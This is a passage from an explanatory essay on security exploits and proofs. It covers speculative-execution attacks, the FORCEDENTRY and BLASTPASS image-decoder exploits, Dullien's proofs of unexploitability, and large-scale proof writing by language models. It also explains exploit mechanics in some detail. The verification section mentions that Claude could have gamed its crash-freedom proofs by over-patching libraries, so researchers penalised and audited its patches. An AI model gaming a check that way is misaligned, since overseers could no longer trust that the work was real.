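| Clear or separate that record too | The kernel's own branches are harmless to each other | Training Solo made them mislead each other |
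| Clean the predictor just before use | Nothing interferes between cleaning and use | TONTOU used an interrupt to do so |

*Training Solo*, published by the research group VUSec in 2025, describes an attack that the group says works even if the separation between programs is perfect. The separation did what its designers intended, but they had assumed that an attack must cross from one program into another. Intel published updates to its processors' internal software for some of the flaws the group found.

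TONTOU followed in 2026. It exploits the gap between cleaning the predictor and using it. With AMD's defence, the gap is only two instructions long. Processors regularly pause for interrupts, such as a timer going off, which kernel developers had regarded as harmless noise. Trujillo and Yan found that an ordinary program could time an interrupt to fall inside the gap and influence the predictor again. On an AMD processor with the latest defences, they read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with about 92% accuracy. In five of ten attempts, they located the file that holds the scrambled administrator password.

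The researchers also caused wrong predictions on Intel chips but did not build a complete attack there. MIT EECS's *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* reports that one of Intel's hardware defences worked on one generation of its processors and failed on another. Knowing which defence a chip has was not enough to tell whether the attack would work. AMD released a patch. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) says the company has seen no complete real-world attack on its processors and plans no further guidance. That is a defensible judgement about risk, since an attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine and the demonstrated leak is slow, but it does not establish that such an attack is impossible.

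Another attack, Branch Target Reuse, followed in September. It affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors, according to *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026). It targets just-in-time compilers, which produce machine code while a program runs and are part of web browsers and the kernel. On Linux, it can reveal the scrambled administrator password in minutes, according to *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* (Underhill, 2026).

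Some engineers have become cautious about promising any protection. *CCX* (2026) describes a system for running protected programs on Arm chips. The system includes defences against these attacks, but the paper calls absolute statements about protection "nearly impossible" because most earlier hardware countermeasures proved insufficient. Others are looking for defences that work without foreseeing each new way to mislead a predictor. Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues, two of whom work at AMD, point out that every such attack needs a secret within reach of the misled processor, so they propose software techniques that keep secrets out of reach no matter what the processor wrongly predicts.

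## FORCEDENTRY: a computer built inside an image decoder

Bangert, Evtyushkin and their colleagues built their x86 machines as demonstrations. In 2021, investigators found a weird machine in an attack on a person's iPhone. It came as an image attached to a message and computed with commands designed for compressing scanned documents.

In March 2021, investigators at Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined a Saudi activist's phone and found Pegasus, spyware that the company NSO Group sells to governments. According to *FORCEDENTRY* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2021), they later found files in the phone's backup that had arrived just before the infection. The file names ended in .gif, but four of the files were PDFs. The group sent the files to Apple on 7 September, and Apple released a patch six days later. Marczak and colleagues believe the attack,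 which they named FORCEDENTRY, had been in use since at least February. They attribute it to NSO with high confidence, partly because the spyware left half-deleted records of a kind they had seen only with Pegasus.

In December 2021, Beer and Groß of Project Zero, Google's security research team, explained how the attack worked. In Pegasus attacks documented in 2016, the target had to click a link in a text message. FORCEDENTRY was the latest of several zero-click exploits linked to NSO since then. It required no action from the target, and the attacker needed only the target's phone number or Apple ID.

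The attack got in through iMessage's handling of animated GIFs. Apple wanted them to loop forever, so its software processed every incoming file with a name ending in .gif before showing the message. Beer and Groß think the developers meant only to copy the file and then change its loop setting. But the function they used decodes and redraws the image, and it determines the format from the file's contents rather than its name. By renaming a file, a sender could therefore reach more than 20 image decoders, with probably hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The decoding happened outside BlastDoor, a restricted environment that Apple had added to iMessage the year before to contain malicious messages. One of those decoders reads PDFs, which can contain images in a format called JBIG2.

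### A format for scanned pages

JBIG2 compresses images in which every pixel is black or white. It dates from the late 1990s, when storage and bandwidth were scarce. JPEG's *Overview of JBIG* lists fax, document archives and print queues among its uses, and office scanners used it to make very small PDFs.

Much of the compression comes from repeated letters. A page of English may contain hundreds of copies of the letter e, so the compression software stores one of them and a list of the places where it belongs. The decoder then draws the same e at each place. The software compares only shapes, so it can confuse similar characters. The JBIG Committee's *14492 FCD* (1999), the final draft of the standard, warned of these substitution errors, which have changed the figures in some scanned invoices.

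A correction called refinement can repair the copies. In the version that Beer and Groß describe, the file also stores the difference between the shared letter and the original. XOR, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match, both finds the difference and applies it. For five pixels in a row, with 1 for black:

| | Pixels |
|---|---|
| Shared letter | 0 1 1 0 1 |
| Original letter | 0 1 0 0 1 |
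| Difference (shared XOR original) | 0 0 1 0 0 |
| Restored letter (shared XOR difference) | 0 1 0 0 1 |

The software can also spread the correction over several steps, so a user can trade accuracy against file size. Each step uses AND, OR, XOR or XNOR (the reverse of XOR) to set, clear or flip pixels.

The JBIG Committee's draft gives a broader reason for these operators. Parts of a page can overlap, for example when text runs across a photograph, so the decoder needs a rule for combining new pixels with those already there. OR adds black pixels to the page, and AND can clear an area before something else goes into it. The committee intended refinement to use a fifth operator, REPLACE, which overwrites the old pixels, but the draft allowed the others too. The attackers used refinement with logical operators in a way that the format allowed but no scanner would have needed.

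### Why it looked incapable of computing

A JBIG2 image is a series of segments, which are in effect drawing commands. The decoder goes through them once, in order, and a segment can refer only to earlier ones. The format has no command for going back or skipping ahead if some condition holds, and no scripting language. Attackers had liked PDFs a decade earlier partly because PDFs could contain programs written in JavaScript, but Apple's PDF reader does not seem to run them. Anyone who knew all this could reasonably conclude that a JBIG2 image can only draw a picture.

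A more suspicious reader might have noticed that the four operators are logic gates and still have seen no danger. As long as the decoder keeps every command within the page, the gates can act only on pixels that came from the file itself. The sender already knows those pixels, so he would gain nothing by having the decoder compute a result that he could work out himself and send as a finished picture.

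### The arithmetic error

Apple's decoder used JBIG2 code from Xpdf, an open-source PDF reader, which contained a classic mistake called an integer overflow. A 32-bit counter can hold numbers up to 4,294,967,295. Adding 1 to that gives 0, much as a car's odometer rolls over. Before drawing text, the decoder added up how many stored letters it would need, to reserve enough memory for them. The attackers' file made this total roll over to a small number.

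The decoder therefore reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. This overwrote, among other things, the decoder's record of the page's height, which it used to check that each command stayed on the page. The recorded height was now enormous, so commands aimed far outside the page passed the check. AND, OR, XOR and XNOR could then read and change other parts of the program's memory as if they were part of the picture.

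The attackers still didn't know where anything was in memory, because phones load programs at random addresses to stop intruders from aiming at a known target. In a web browser, an attacker would get round this by using JavaScript to look through memory and calculate where to write next. The image decoder had no scripting language, and the file couldn't receive further input from the attackers once they had sent it, so all the calculation had to happen in a single pass through one image.

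### Seventy thousand drawing commands

XOR with 1 flips a bit, so an AND followed by an XOR with 1 makes a NAND gate, and NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit. The attackers applied the operators to single bits instead of whole letters. With more than 70,000 segment commands, they built what Beer and Groß call a small computer architecture, with registers to hold values, an adder for 64-bit numbers and a comparator to compare them.

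The published analysis doesn't give the circuits, but the textbook way of adding two binary numbers shows why these operators are enough. It works from right to left, like addition on paper, with a carry from each column to the next. If a and b are the two bits in a column and c is the carry coming in, then

sum = a XOR b XOR c

next carry = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b)).

For a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, the sum is 0 and the next carry is 1, which is correct because 1 + 1 is 10 in binary. Both lines use a XOR b, which only has to be computed once, so each column takes five operations and a 64-bit addition takes about 320. A textbook comparator is simpler. XOR gives 0 wherever two bits match, so two 64-bit numbers are equal if it gives 0 in all 64 columns.

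At one such operation per command, 70,000 commands would cover only about 200 additions, so this was a very small computer. But it could search memory for what the attackers needed and calculate the addresses.

Beer and Groß call the format Turing-complete and consider the result computationally equivalent to JavaScript, though slower. This slightly overstates what one file can do. Each command runs once in a single pass, so the sender has to write out every repetition in advance, and the file's length limits how long the computation can be. By the definition used for C++ templates, one such file is a large circuit with memory rather than a universal machine. This limit did not protect the activist, because a sender who needs more steps can send a longer file.

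### What the specification contained and what it didn't

FORCEDENTRY needed both the logical operators and the overflow. The public specification had described the operators and their purpose for more than twenty years, but no specification included the overflow. Without the overflow, the operators could only have drawn a picture. The overflow would still have damaged memory on its own, but the attackers would have needed another way to find their targets.

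Someone defending the strong reading could reply that JBIG2's design was sound and only the code was faulty. This is fair, and it separates the case from C++ templates and Dolan's `mov` programs, which follow every published rule. But the activist's phone ran the faulty code, so a JBIG2 image could change more than its own page even though the format doesn't allow it. Nobody could have found that out by reading the standard. The code was public, so a careful reader could in principle have spotted the error, but it stayed in Apple's products until someone used it.

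Like Spectre, FORCEDENTRY broke a limit on access that had looked easy to establish. A JBIG2 command is supposed to access only the page and other parts of the same image, but an error in a single sum let commands access memory outside them.

### From the image to the phone

The logic circuit was built only to start another program. In the second part of their analysis, Beer and Groß (2022) found that program hidden in the image data. It was written as an NSExpression, part of a small language that Apple provides for tasks such as filtering a list for names that begin with t.

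Until 2007 that language had only five extra functions: sum, count, minimum, maximum and average. Apple then extended it so that an expression could call almost any function in the system, which made expressions "effectively Objective-C scripts". Developers wrote many iPhone apps in Objective-C. The attackers used this extension to delete the image that carried the attack, break out of the restricted process that decoded it, and download the next stage from a server. This part of the attack did not corrupt memory, so even the newest defences against memory corruption did not stop it. Beer and Groß say it is unclear where the features this part uses end and the vulnerabilities begin.

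Apple changed several links in this chain:

| Release | Change | What it took from the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| iOS 14.8, 13 September 2021 | Better checking of the input behind the overflow | The bug |
| iOS 15.0, 20 September 2021 | GIF decoding moved entirely into BlastDoor | The way round BlastDoor |
| iOS 14.8.1, 26 October 2021 | Fewer image formats reachable through a renamed GIF | Access to obscure decoders |
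| iOS 15.1 | NSExpressions barred from some operations with major side effects | Much of the power of the next stage |

Apple (2021) described the first of these in one line, as an integer overflow "addressed with improved input validation." None of the four changes concerned the logical operators, which a decoder needs to display ordinary scans. The operators are harmless once the page's bounds are restored. But the fix removes only one way of losing those bounds, and another bug with the same effect would make the operators useful to an attacker again.

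### BLASTPASS, which needed no such computer

Attacks through iMessage continued after the changes. In September 2023, Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) reported another zero-click exploit that delivered Pegasus to an employee of a civil society organisation based in Washington. The exploit worked on iOS 16.6, then the latest version. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* describes a case in which investigators found signs of infection from December 2025 and January 2026.

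BLASTPASS looked very much like FORCEDENTRY. It too used a mislabelled image, a .png file that was really in the WebP format, and exploited a memory error in a decoder for compressed images. WebP also has reversible pixel transformations, which play a similar role to JBIG2's refinement steps. In *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (March 2025), Beer started from the hunch that the attackers had built another weird machine, this time from WebP's transformations. He wrote software to read every bit of the compressed picture and see which features it used.

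He called the hunch "completely wrong." The compressed picture was only 1,052 bytes, nearly all of it tables that triggered the error. A long series of image commands also couldn't follow the tables, because the decoder detects that they are bad just after they damage memory and stops reading the image a few lines of code later.

The BLASTPASS attackers didn't need to search memory because they already knew where everything was. Their file contained many addresses that were correct for the target phone, including the random offset that was supposed to be secret. Beer thinks a separate exploit had probably obtained the offset first, through messages for HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices. FORCEDENTRY had to find the addresses and take control within one file. Because BLASTPASS split these jobs, the attackers could do their arithmetic on their own computers before sending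 the image.

BLASTPASS did later run a large NSExpression, despite the restrictions Apple introduced in iOS 15.1. The attack therefore still included a program, but the attackers wrote it in a language Apple had supplied and did not need to build a computer out of image commands. A proof that the WebP decoder could not perform general computation would not have protected the phone, because the damage came from one small write outside the decoder's memory. The useful bound for a phone's owner is that no image can change memory outside its own.

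Beer's wrong guess is some evidence about the modest reading. He knew FORCEDENTRY as well as anyone outside NSO, and he had correctly identified the feature of WebP most likely to serve as a computer. He knew enough to choose a sensible place to look, but not enough to predict what he would find there. His result shows that these attackers had no use for a weird machine, but it doesn't rule out building one from WebP's transformations.

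The same expectation would have been right about an attack on Samsung phones. Google Project Zero (2025) examined six malicious images that had surfaced between July 2024 and February 2025, apparently after people received them over WhatsApp. They were in DNG, a format for unprocessed photographs that lets a camera leave jobs such as lens correction to the software that opens the picture. A DNG file normally lists a handful of these jobs as commands, but the one the team analysed listed thousands. A bug let the commands reach beyond the image's memory, and they carried out the rest of the attack. Project Zero calls them a weird machine that the DNG specification and its implementation provide. The bug was shallow, and the team thinks ordinary testing with malformed files could have found it. Samsung fixed it in April 2025.

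These cases are too few to show how often attackers compute with image commands. Investigators can analyze only the exploits they catch, and in *The DNG Weird Machine*, a conference talk on the Samsung attack, Sevens notes that researchers have documented fewer such exploits on Android than on iPhones. Engineers can still learn from these cases to be wary of any file format whose commands can both read and rewrite the same memory.

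## Proving what a program cannot do

The owner of a phone would like a guarantee that no image can change memory outside the part set aside for it. Researchers can prove such guarantees for some programs. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), Dullien gives a small example with two versions of a server that do exactly the same job. He proves that one is safe and shows that he can break the other.

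### The intended machine and its emulator

Every real program has finite memory, so we can describe it as a finite-state machine, which is a set of states with a rule that gives the next state and any output for each state and input. Dullien starts from the machine that the developer wants, which he calls the intended finite-state machine. It often exists only in the developer's head or in an incomplete specification, but without some idea of it nobody could say what counts as a bug. The program emulates this machine on a general-purpose processor.

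In his example, the intended machine is a server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of 32-bit numbers, each consisting of a password and a secret. A user sends one pair at a time:

- If the password is new and there is room, the server stores the pair.
- If the server already holds that password, it prints the stored secret and deletes the stored pair.
- If either number is 0, or the password is new and the server is full, it prints 0.

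Each possible collection of stored pairs is one state of the intended machine. The program runs on an imaginary computer with 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each. A state of this computer consists of the contents of every cell and the program line that comes next. Many such states can represent the same collection of pairs, because the pairs can sit in different places in memory. Dullien divides the computer's states into three sets:

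| Set | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sane | Represents a state of the intended machine | Three pairs in memory, with the server waiting for input |
| Transitory | Occurs partway through an intended change and always leads to the intended result, whatever input follows and before any output | The server has written a new password but not yet its secret |
| Weird | Everything else | Two stored pairs with the same password |

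A computer can enter a weird state because of a programmer's mistake, a hardware fault such as Rowhammer, or an error in copying the program. Dullien formally defines the weird machine as the computer that results when the program keeps running from such a state, and an exploit as a program for that machine that violates a security property the developer wanted.

His definition is narrower than common usage. C++ templates and Rebane's style-sheet processor never leave their intended states, so by his definition they are not weird machines, even though it is surprising that they can compute. The circuit in the FORCEDENTRY image is a weird machine because it ran only after the decoder had damaged its own memory.

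### A game with a bound

The server should give out a secret only to someone who knows or guesses the password. Dullien makes this precise with a game of the kind that cryptographers use:

1. The attacker writes a program to communicate with the server.
2. The defender picks a password and a secret at random.
3. The attacker's program exchanges as many messages with the server as the attacker likes.
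4. The defender sends the password and secret to the server.
5. The attacker's program exchanges as many further messages as the attacker likes.

The attacker wins if the server prints the defender's secret. The server is secure if, for every program the attacker could write,

P(the server prints the secret) ≤ n / 2^32,

where n is the total number of messages the attacker sends. There are 2^32 different 32-bit numbers, about 4.3 billion, so the bound allows the attacker one guess per message. Someone who sends a million messages has at most about one chance in 4,300.

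Dullien then allows the attacker to pause the server once, at any moment during step 5, flip any single bit in memory and let the server continue. The attacker cannot change the first seven cells, which stand for the processor's registers. Dullien chose to give the attacker more control than most real attackers have because a program that withstands this attacker also withstands weaker ones.

### One flipped bit

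Dullien wrote two versions of the server. One keeps the pairs in a flat array of 5,000 slots and looks through them one by one at every request. The other uses linked lists to save time. Each entry has a third cell with the address of the next used entry, so the server can skip the empty ones.

To attack the linked-list version, the attacker first stores three pairs. After the defender has stored the secret, the attacker deletes two of the three and puts two new pairs in their places. One of the attacker's entries now lies directly before the defender's, and another of the attacker's entries holds its address. The attacker flips one bit of that address, which changes it from 6 to 7, and the server now reads the entry one cell too late:

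| Cell | Contents | Correct reading | Reading after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Attacker's password | Password | Skipped |
| 7 | Attacker's secret | Secret | Password |
| 8 | Address of the next entry | Next address | Secret |
| 9 | Defender's password | Password of another entry | Next address |

The attacker sends the number in cell 7 as a password. The server finds a match, prints cell 8 and deletes the entry by writing the address of the next free space, here 12, into the cell it treats as the entry's "next address". That cell is now cell 9, which holds the defender's password, so the password becomes 12. The attacker then sends 12, and the server prints the defender's secret. The attack takes nine messages and always works, but under the bound, nine messages should succeed with a probability of at most about one in 477 million.

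The array version has no addresses in the memory the attacker can change, so a flipped bit can only alter a password or a secret. Dullien lists every possible effect:

| Effect of the flip | Resulting state | What an attacker without the flip could do |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a password | Sane | Retrieve a known pair and store it again with the new password |
| Changes a secret | Sane | Retrieve a known pair and store it again with the new secret |
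| Turns a password into 0, which empties the slot | Sane | Delete the pair by sending its password |
| Makes two passwords the same | Weird | Get the same output from ordinary requests |
| Turns a secret into 0 | Weird | Make the server print 0 by sending a pair of zeros |

If the attacker flips a bit of the defender's password, the result is still a random number that the attacker doesn't know. From either kind of weird state, the server can only move to another of the same kind or return to a sane state. An attacker without the flip can therefore always imitate one who has it. This may require filling other slots with dummy pairs and emptying them again, which takes at most 10,000 extra messages. The flip helps the attacker no more than 10,000 extra guesses would, so the chance of success with n messages is at most (n + 10,000) / 2^32. For nine messages, that is about one in 429,000.

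Dullien makes the slightly stronger claim that the flip gives the attacker an advantage of less than one bit, meaning that it cannot double the chance of success. His argument supports this only for attacks of at least 10,000 messages, but shorter attacks have a tiny chance of success anyway. He also assumes that the array version is secure when nobody flips a bit, and he leaves readers to confirm two facts about the code by inspection, which they can do because it is only 45 lines long.

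The computer's memory can hold 2^2,097,152 different patterns, far too many to check, but the proof doesn't require checking them because one flip can have only five kinds of effect. That limit depends on how the programmer chose to store the pairs. Both versions emulate the same intended machine, so a reader couldn't work out which one keeps its bound from even a perfect specification of the server. The programmer of the linked-list version chose that design for speed, which was a sensible reason.

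### Why Turing-completeness is the wrong test

Security researchers often try to show how dangerous a flaw is by proving that it is Turing-complete, meaning that an attacker can use it to perform any computation. In a 2018 blog post, *Our misuse of "Turing completeness" and "weird machine" is harmful and confusing*, Dullien objects that such a proof doesn't show how dangerous the flaw is, since even ordinary font-drawing software is Turing-complete. An attacker usually wants integer arithmetic and the ability to read and write memory anywhere. Whether a flaw provides these depends on which states the attacker can reach.

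Dullien's two example servers support his argument. The attack on the linked lists needed only two messages after the flip and hardly any computation, yet it broke the security property completely. The server under attack also ran its lines in an order the developer had intended, so a defence that only watches for unexpected jumps would have missed the attack. Dullien prefers defences that detect whole classes of weird states and stop the program quickly. He argues that blocking one attack technique is like banning one phrase in a programming language, because attackers need to find a way round it only once.

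*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) criticises the idea of an intended machine, because programmers rarely think of their programs as state machines and nobody can inspect their thoughts. It uses the rules of the programming language as the standard instead. It defines an exploit as something that makes the compiled program do what no surrounding code could make the original program do. For example, a program looks up one customer by number, but the compiled version pastes the user's input into a database command as text. Entering "0 OR true" returns the whole customer table, which the original program could never print.

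This standard is easier to check, but it misses some attacks. Paykin and colleagues describe a C program with a password written into its code. An overlong input makes the program print the password, but by their definition this is not an exploit, because harmless code could have printed the same text. The definition covers only the protections the language provides, so developers still have to state what they want to keep secret.

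### What Rice's theorem rules out

Dullien's proof covers one short program. A tool that could determine whether any given program is safe would be far more useful, but Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that nobody can build one. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on what a program computes, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

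The proof shows that such a tool would solve Turing's halting problem. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever print a certain secret. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P with its output hidden, then prints the secret. The new program prints the secret if and only if P halts. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Turing had proved impossible.

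The theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through all of the computer's states, but even Dullien's toy computer has far too many to check.

No procedure can decide for every access-control system whether someone could ever gain a particular permission, either. These systems record who may do what and provide commands for changing those permissions. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved the result in 1976 by building a Turing machine out of permissions, with users as the cells of the tape (recounted in Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026, *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security*). Their construction was deliberately artificial, and nobody would use such a system in practice.

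Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints 0 for every input cannot reveal a secret. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes fails to reach an answer. The compiler for the programming language Rust rejects ordinary code unless it can verify that the code uses memory safely. It therefore rejects some safe programs, which programmers then rewrite in a form it can check.

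### Formats and languages that are easier to check

Language-theoretic security applies the same idea to input. Meredith Patterson, Len Sassaman and others have developed this approach since 2005. It treats the inputs a program should accept as a language with a grammar. Developers should define that grammar exactly, keep it as simple as the job allows, and check the whole input against it before acting on any part.

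A simple grammar makes more questions answerable. A machine with a fixed number of states can recognise a date written as eight digits, and an algorithm can check whether two such machines accept exactly the same inputs. If recognising valid input takes a general-purpose computer, no algorithm can compare two recognisers in every case. Attackers can exploit differences in how two programs read the same input. In 2013, researchers found that an Android app package could contain two files with the same name. The code that verified the developer's signature read one file and the installer used the other, so an attacker could add malicious code to a signed app.

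Restricted programming languages help in a similar way. Crema, for example, is deliberately too weak to be Turing-complete. Researchers used it to write the part of a mail server that reads incoming commands. An automatic analysis tool covered more of the code, while exploring fewer states, than it did with the same part of the established mail server qmail.

This advice would have helped against FORCEDENTRY. A separate check that added up the letters correctly could have rejected the image before the decoder drew anything. Apple later accepted fewer formats through renamed GIFs, which also fits the advice. But some formats need to be powerful, such as web pages that run scripts. A simple input language is also not enough on its own. Dullien's server accepts only pairs of numbers, and one flipped bit still broke the linked-list version.

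### From seL4 to 123 libraries

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, usually with a proof checker, a small program that examines every step of the proof. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, or very small operating system core. Few other projects could put as much work into verification. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that seL4's developers needed about two person-years to build it and twenty to verify it. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the proof at 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C code, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

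Language models have made proofs much easier to write. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers proofs one of the best uses for these models, because it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense. The proof checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model tries again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports the largest effort of this kind so far. Anthropic worked with the company Theorem to have its model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

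Lim and colleagues started with fuzz harnesses that the libraries' developers had already written. These are small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. The team compiled each harness and its library into a single program for RISC-V processors, with extra checks that turn silent memory errors into crashes. Software then generated a theorem stating that this program never crashes on inputs smaller than 64 MB, and Claude wrote the proof. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version. Claude could have cheated by changing a program so much that it trivially couldn't crash, so the team penalised patches and audited all of them.

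The team did this for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. Each proof covers every possible input below 64 MB, which testing could never do because there are more than 2^500,000,000 of them.

Each proof covers only the way its harness uses the library. Lim and colleagues show what such a proof can miss, using a small example library that reads data in pieces. The harness opens some data, reads from it once and closes it, which can never cause a memory error. But the reading function mistakenly limits each request to the total size of the data instead of the amount that remains. If the data is 64 bytes long and a program reads 40 bytes twice, the second read starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end. The theorem about the harness is true, but a program can still use the library legally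 and cause a memory error.

Lim and colleagues therefore propose harnesses that can make any legal sequence of calls, so that a proof would cover every program that follows the library's rules. They wrote them for 29 libraries and published them as a challenge. The proofs will be harder because they must account for arbitrarily long sequences of calls and any state the library keeps between calls.

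Other teams have proved different properties or worked on more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program on x86, which is harder to describe mathematically than RISC-V. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind and Google proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One of these is forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. This property is much closer to what Signal's users care about than "never crashes" is.

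### The machine in the proof and the machine on the desk

The checker verifies the Signal proofs, which are about 6.5 million lines long. The proofs also rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the description of how the processor behaves. Every proof about software depends on such a description. If it is wrong or incomplete, the program can still do what the theorem rules out, even if the proof is valid.

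Julien Vanegue showed in 2014 that weird machines can arise even in a system built around proofs. In proof-carrying code, a program arrives with a proof that it is safe, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. According to Dullien's summary of Vanegue's paper, weird machines arise when the system fails to capture all the conditions for safe execution. A program can then pass the check and still reach states that the system's designers meant to exclude.

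The same gap can exist between a program and the software that supports it. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described random tests of a version of the compression library zlib that its developers had verified with the proof system Lean. The tests found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. jmason.ie's post of the same name (2026) quotes the totals: 105 million runs, no memory errors in the application code, and two bugs outside what the proofs covered.

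Verified compilers can have similar limits. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program should. But Paykin and colleagues point out that the proof no longer applies once a program does something that the C standard leaves undefined, such as accessing memory beyond the end of an array. Attackers often exploit this kind of error.

Descriptions of processors also contain mistakes. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about xv6, a small operating system, that took 1.6 million lines to cover 6,657 lines of code. The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the RISC-V processor description they used for the proof.

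A description of the hardware can also contain no mistakes but still omit something that matters, as Spectre showed for descriptions that leave out timing. Dullien's proof for the array version allows for one flipped bit but doesn't cover an attacker who can flip several. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the description, but people have to examine the hardware to find out whether the description is accurate.

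## Thompson's evolved circuit: a search that used physics its designer had not modelled

A description of a chip can leave out something important even when nobody is attacking the chip. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, reported an electronic circuit that depended on properties of its chip that no logic diagram shows. Thompson had designed only the process that produced the circuit, which tried random circuits, kept the best and altered them. He chose a score and a search method, as developers do when they train a language model by gradient descent.

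### Telling two tones apart

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuit an engineer can change by writing new bits to its memory. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. Each cell could apply any logical operation to two inputs and exchange signals with its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits set all 100 cells, so there were 2^1800 possible circuits to search.

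The circuit had to tell apart two square waves, which are signals that switch regularly between high and low. One repeated 1,000 times a second (1 kHz) and the other 10,000 times (10 kHz). The output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the input, but Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts 200,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 cells could not do the task.

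His program was a genetic algorithm, a search loosely modelled on breeding:

1. Make 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string onto the real chip and play it five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order.
3. Score each circuit by how much its output differs between the two tones.
4. Copy the best string unchanged into the next generation. Make the other 49 from parents in the current one, favouring those with high scores, often by joining parts of two strings and then flipping an average of 2.7 bits.
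5. Return to step 2.

Apart from some scaling, the score was

score = |average output during 1 kHz − average output during 10 kHz|.

Thompson calibrated the score so that a circuit that copied its input would score zero. In earlier experiments he had recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1. Those experiments failed, and he concluded that the score has to reward very small improvements. Testing a circuit took five seconds, so 5,000 generations of 50 circuits took about two weeks to test.

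| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| First | 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct except for rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct |

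The two outputs swapped during the search, which was possible because the score measured only the size of the difference between them. Thompson wrote that some of the intermediate waveforms would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The final circuit also gave steady outputs for tones not used in the search, with 5 volts for those above about 4.5 kHz and 0 volts for those below about 1.6 kHz.

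### Cells with no path to the output

To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson traced every route by which a signal could reach the output. Only about half of the cells and wires lay on such a route. He then wrote a program that set one cell after another to a constant 0 or 1 and kept the change if the circuit still worked. This left 32 cells that he could not hold constant without making the circuit worse.

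Several of these 32 cells had no route to the output. Holding some of them at a constant value caused only occasional stray pulses or a short delay. Holding one of them constant made the circuit perform much worse, although none of its neighbours used its result. Thompson suggested that these cells affected the others through the chip's power wiring or electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one wire disturbs another nearby. They all lie on or beside the paths of signals whose delays were critical, so they probably adjust the timing slightly.

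Later measurements made it harder to explain how the circuit times its input. When the input goes high, all detectable activity in the circuit stops within about 20 nanoseconds. The input then stays high for 50 or 500 microseconds, depending on the tone. Within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, the output has settled at the right value, so something on the chip must have recorded how long the input was high. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, suggest that the cause may be parasitic capacitance, the storage of electric charge in parts of a chip not meant to store it.

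A cell is a group of transistors that strongly amplifies its input. It acts as a logic gate only if its signals have time to settle at fully high or fully low, and engineers follow design rules, such as using a clock, to make sure they do. The people who doubted that 100 cells could do the job were probably thinking of them as gates. Thompson had deliberately left out these design rules because he wanted the search to use whatever the silicon could do, so he expected an unconventional circuit. But knowing the algorithm fully did not tell him what physical effect the circuit would use.

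Knowing the process was more useful for predicting the conditions in which the circuit would work. The chip's temperature had varied by about 10 °C during the experiment, and the finished circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones began to flicker. Thompson thought it unreasonable to expect more, since the circuit could measure time only through components whose behaviour changes with temperature. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) makes the circuit sound more fragile, saying that it worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions.

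Thompson also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the population had a perfect circuit for the new position.

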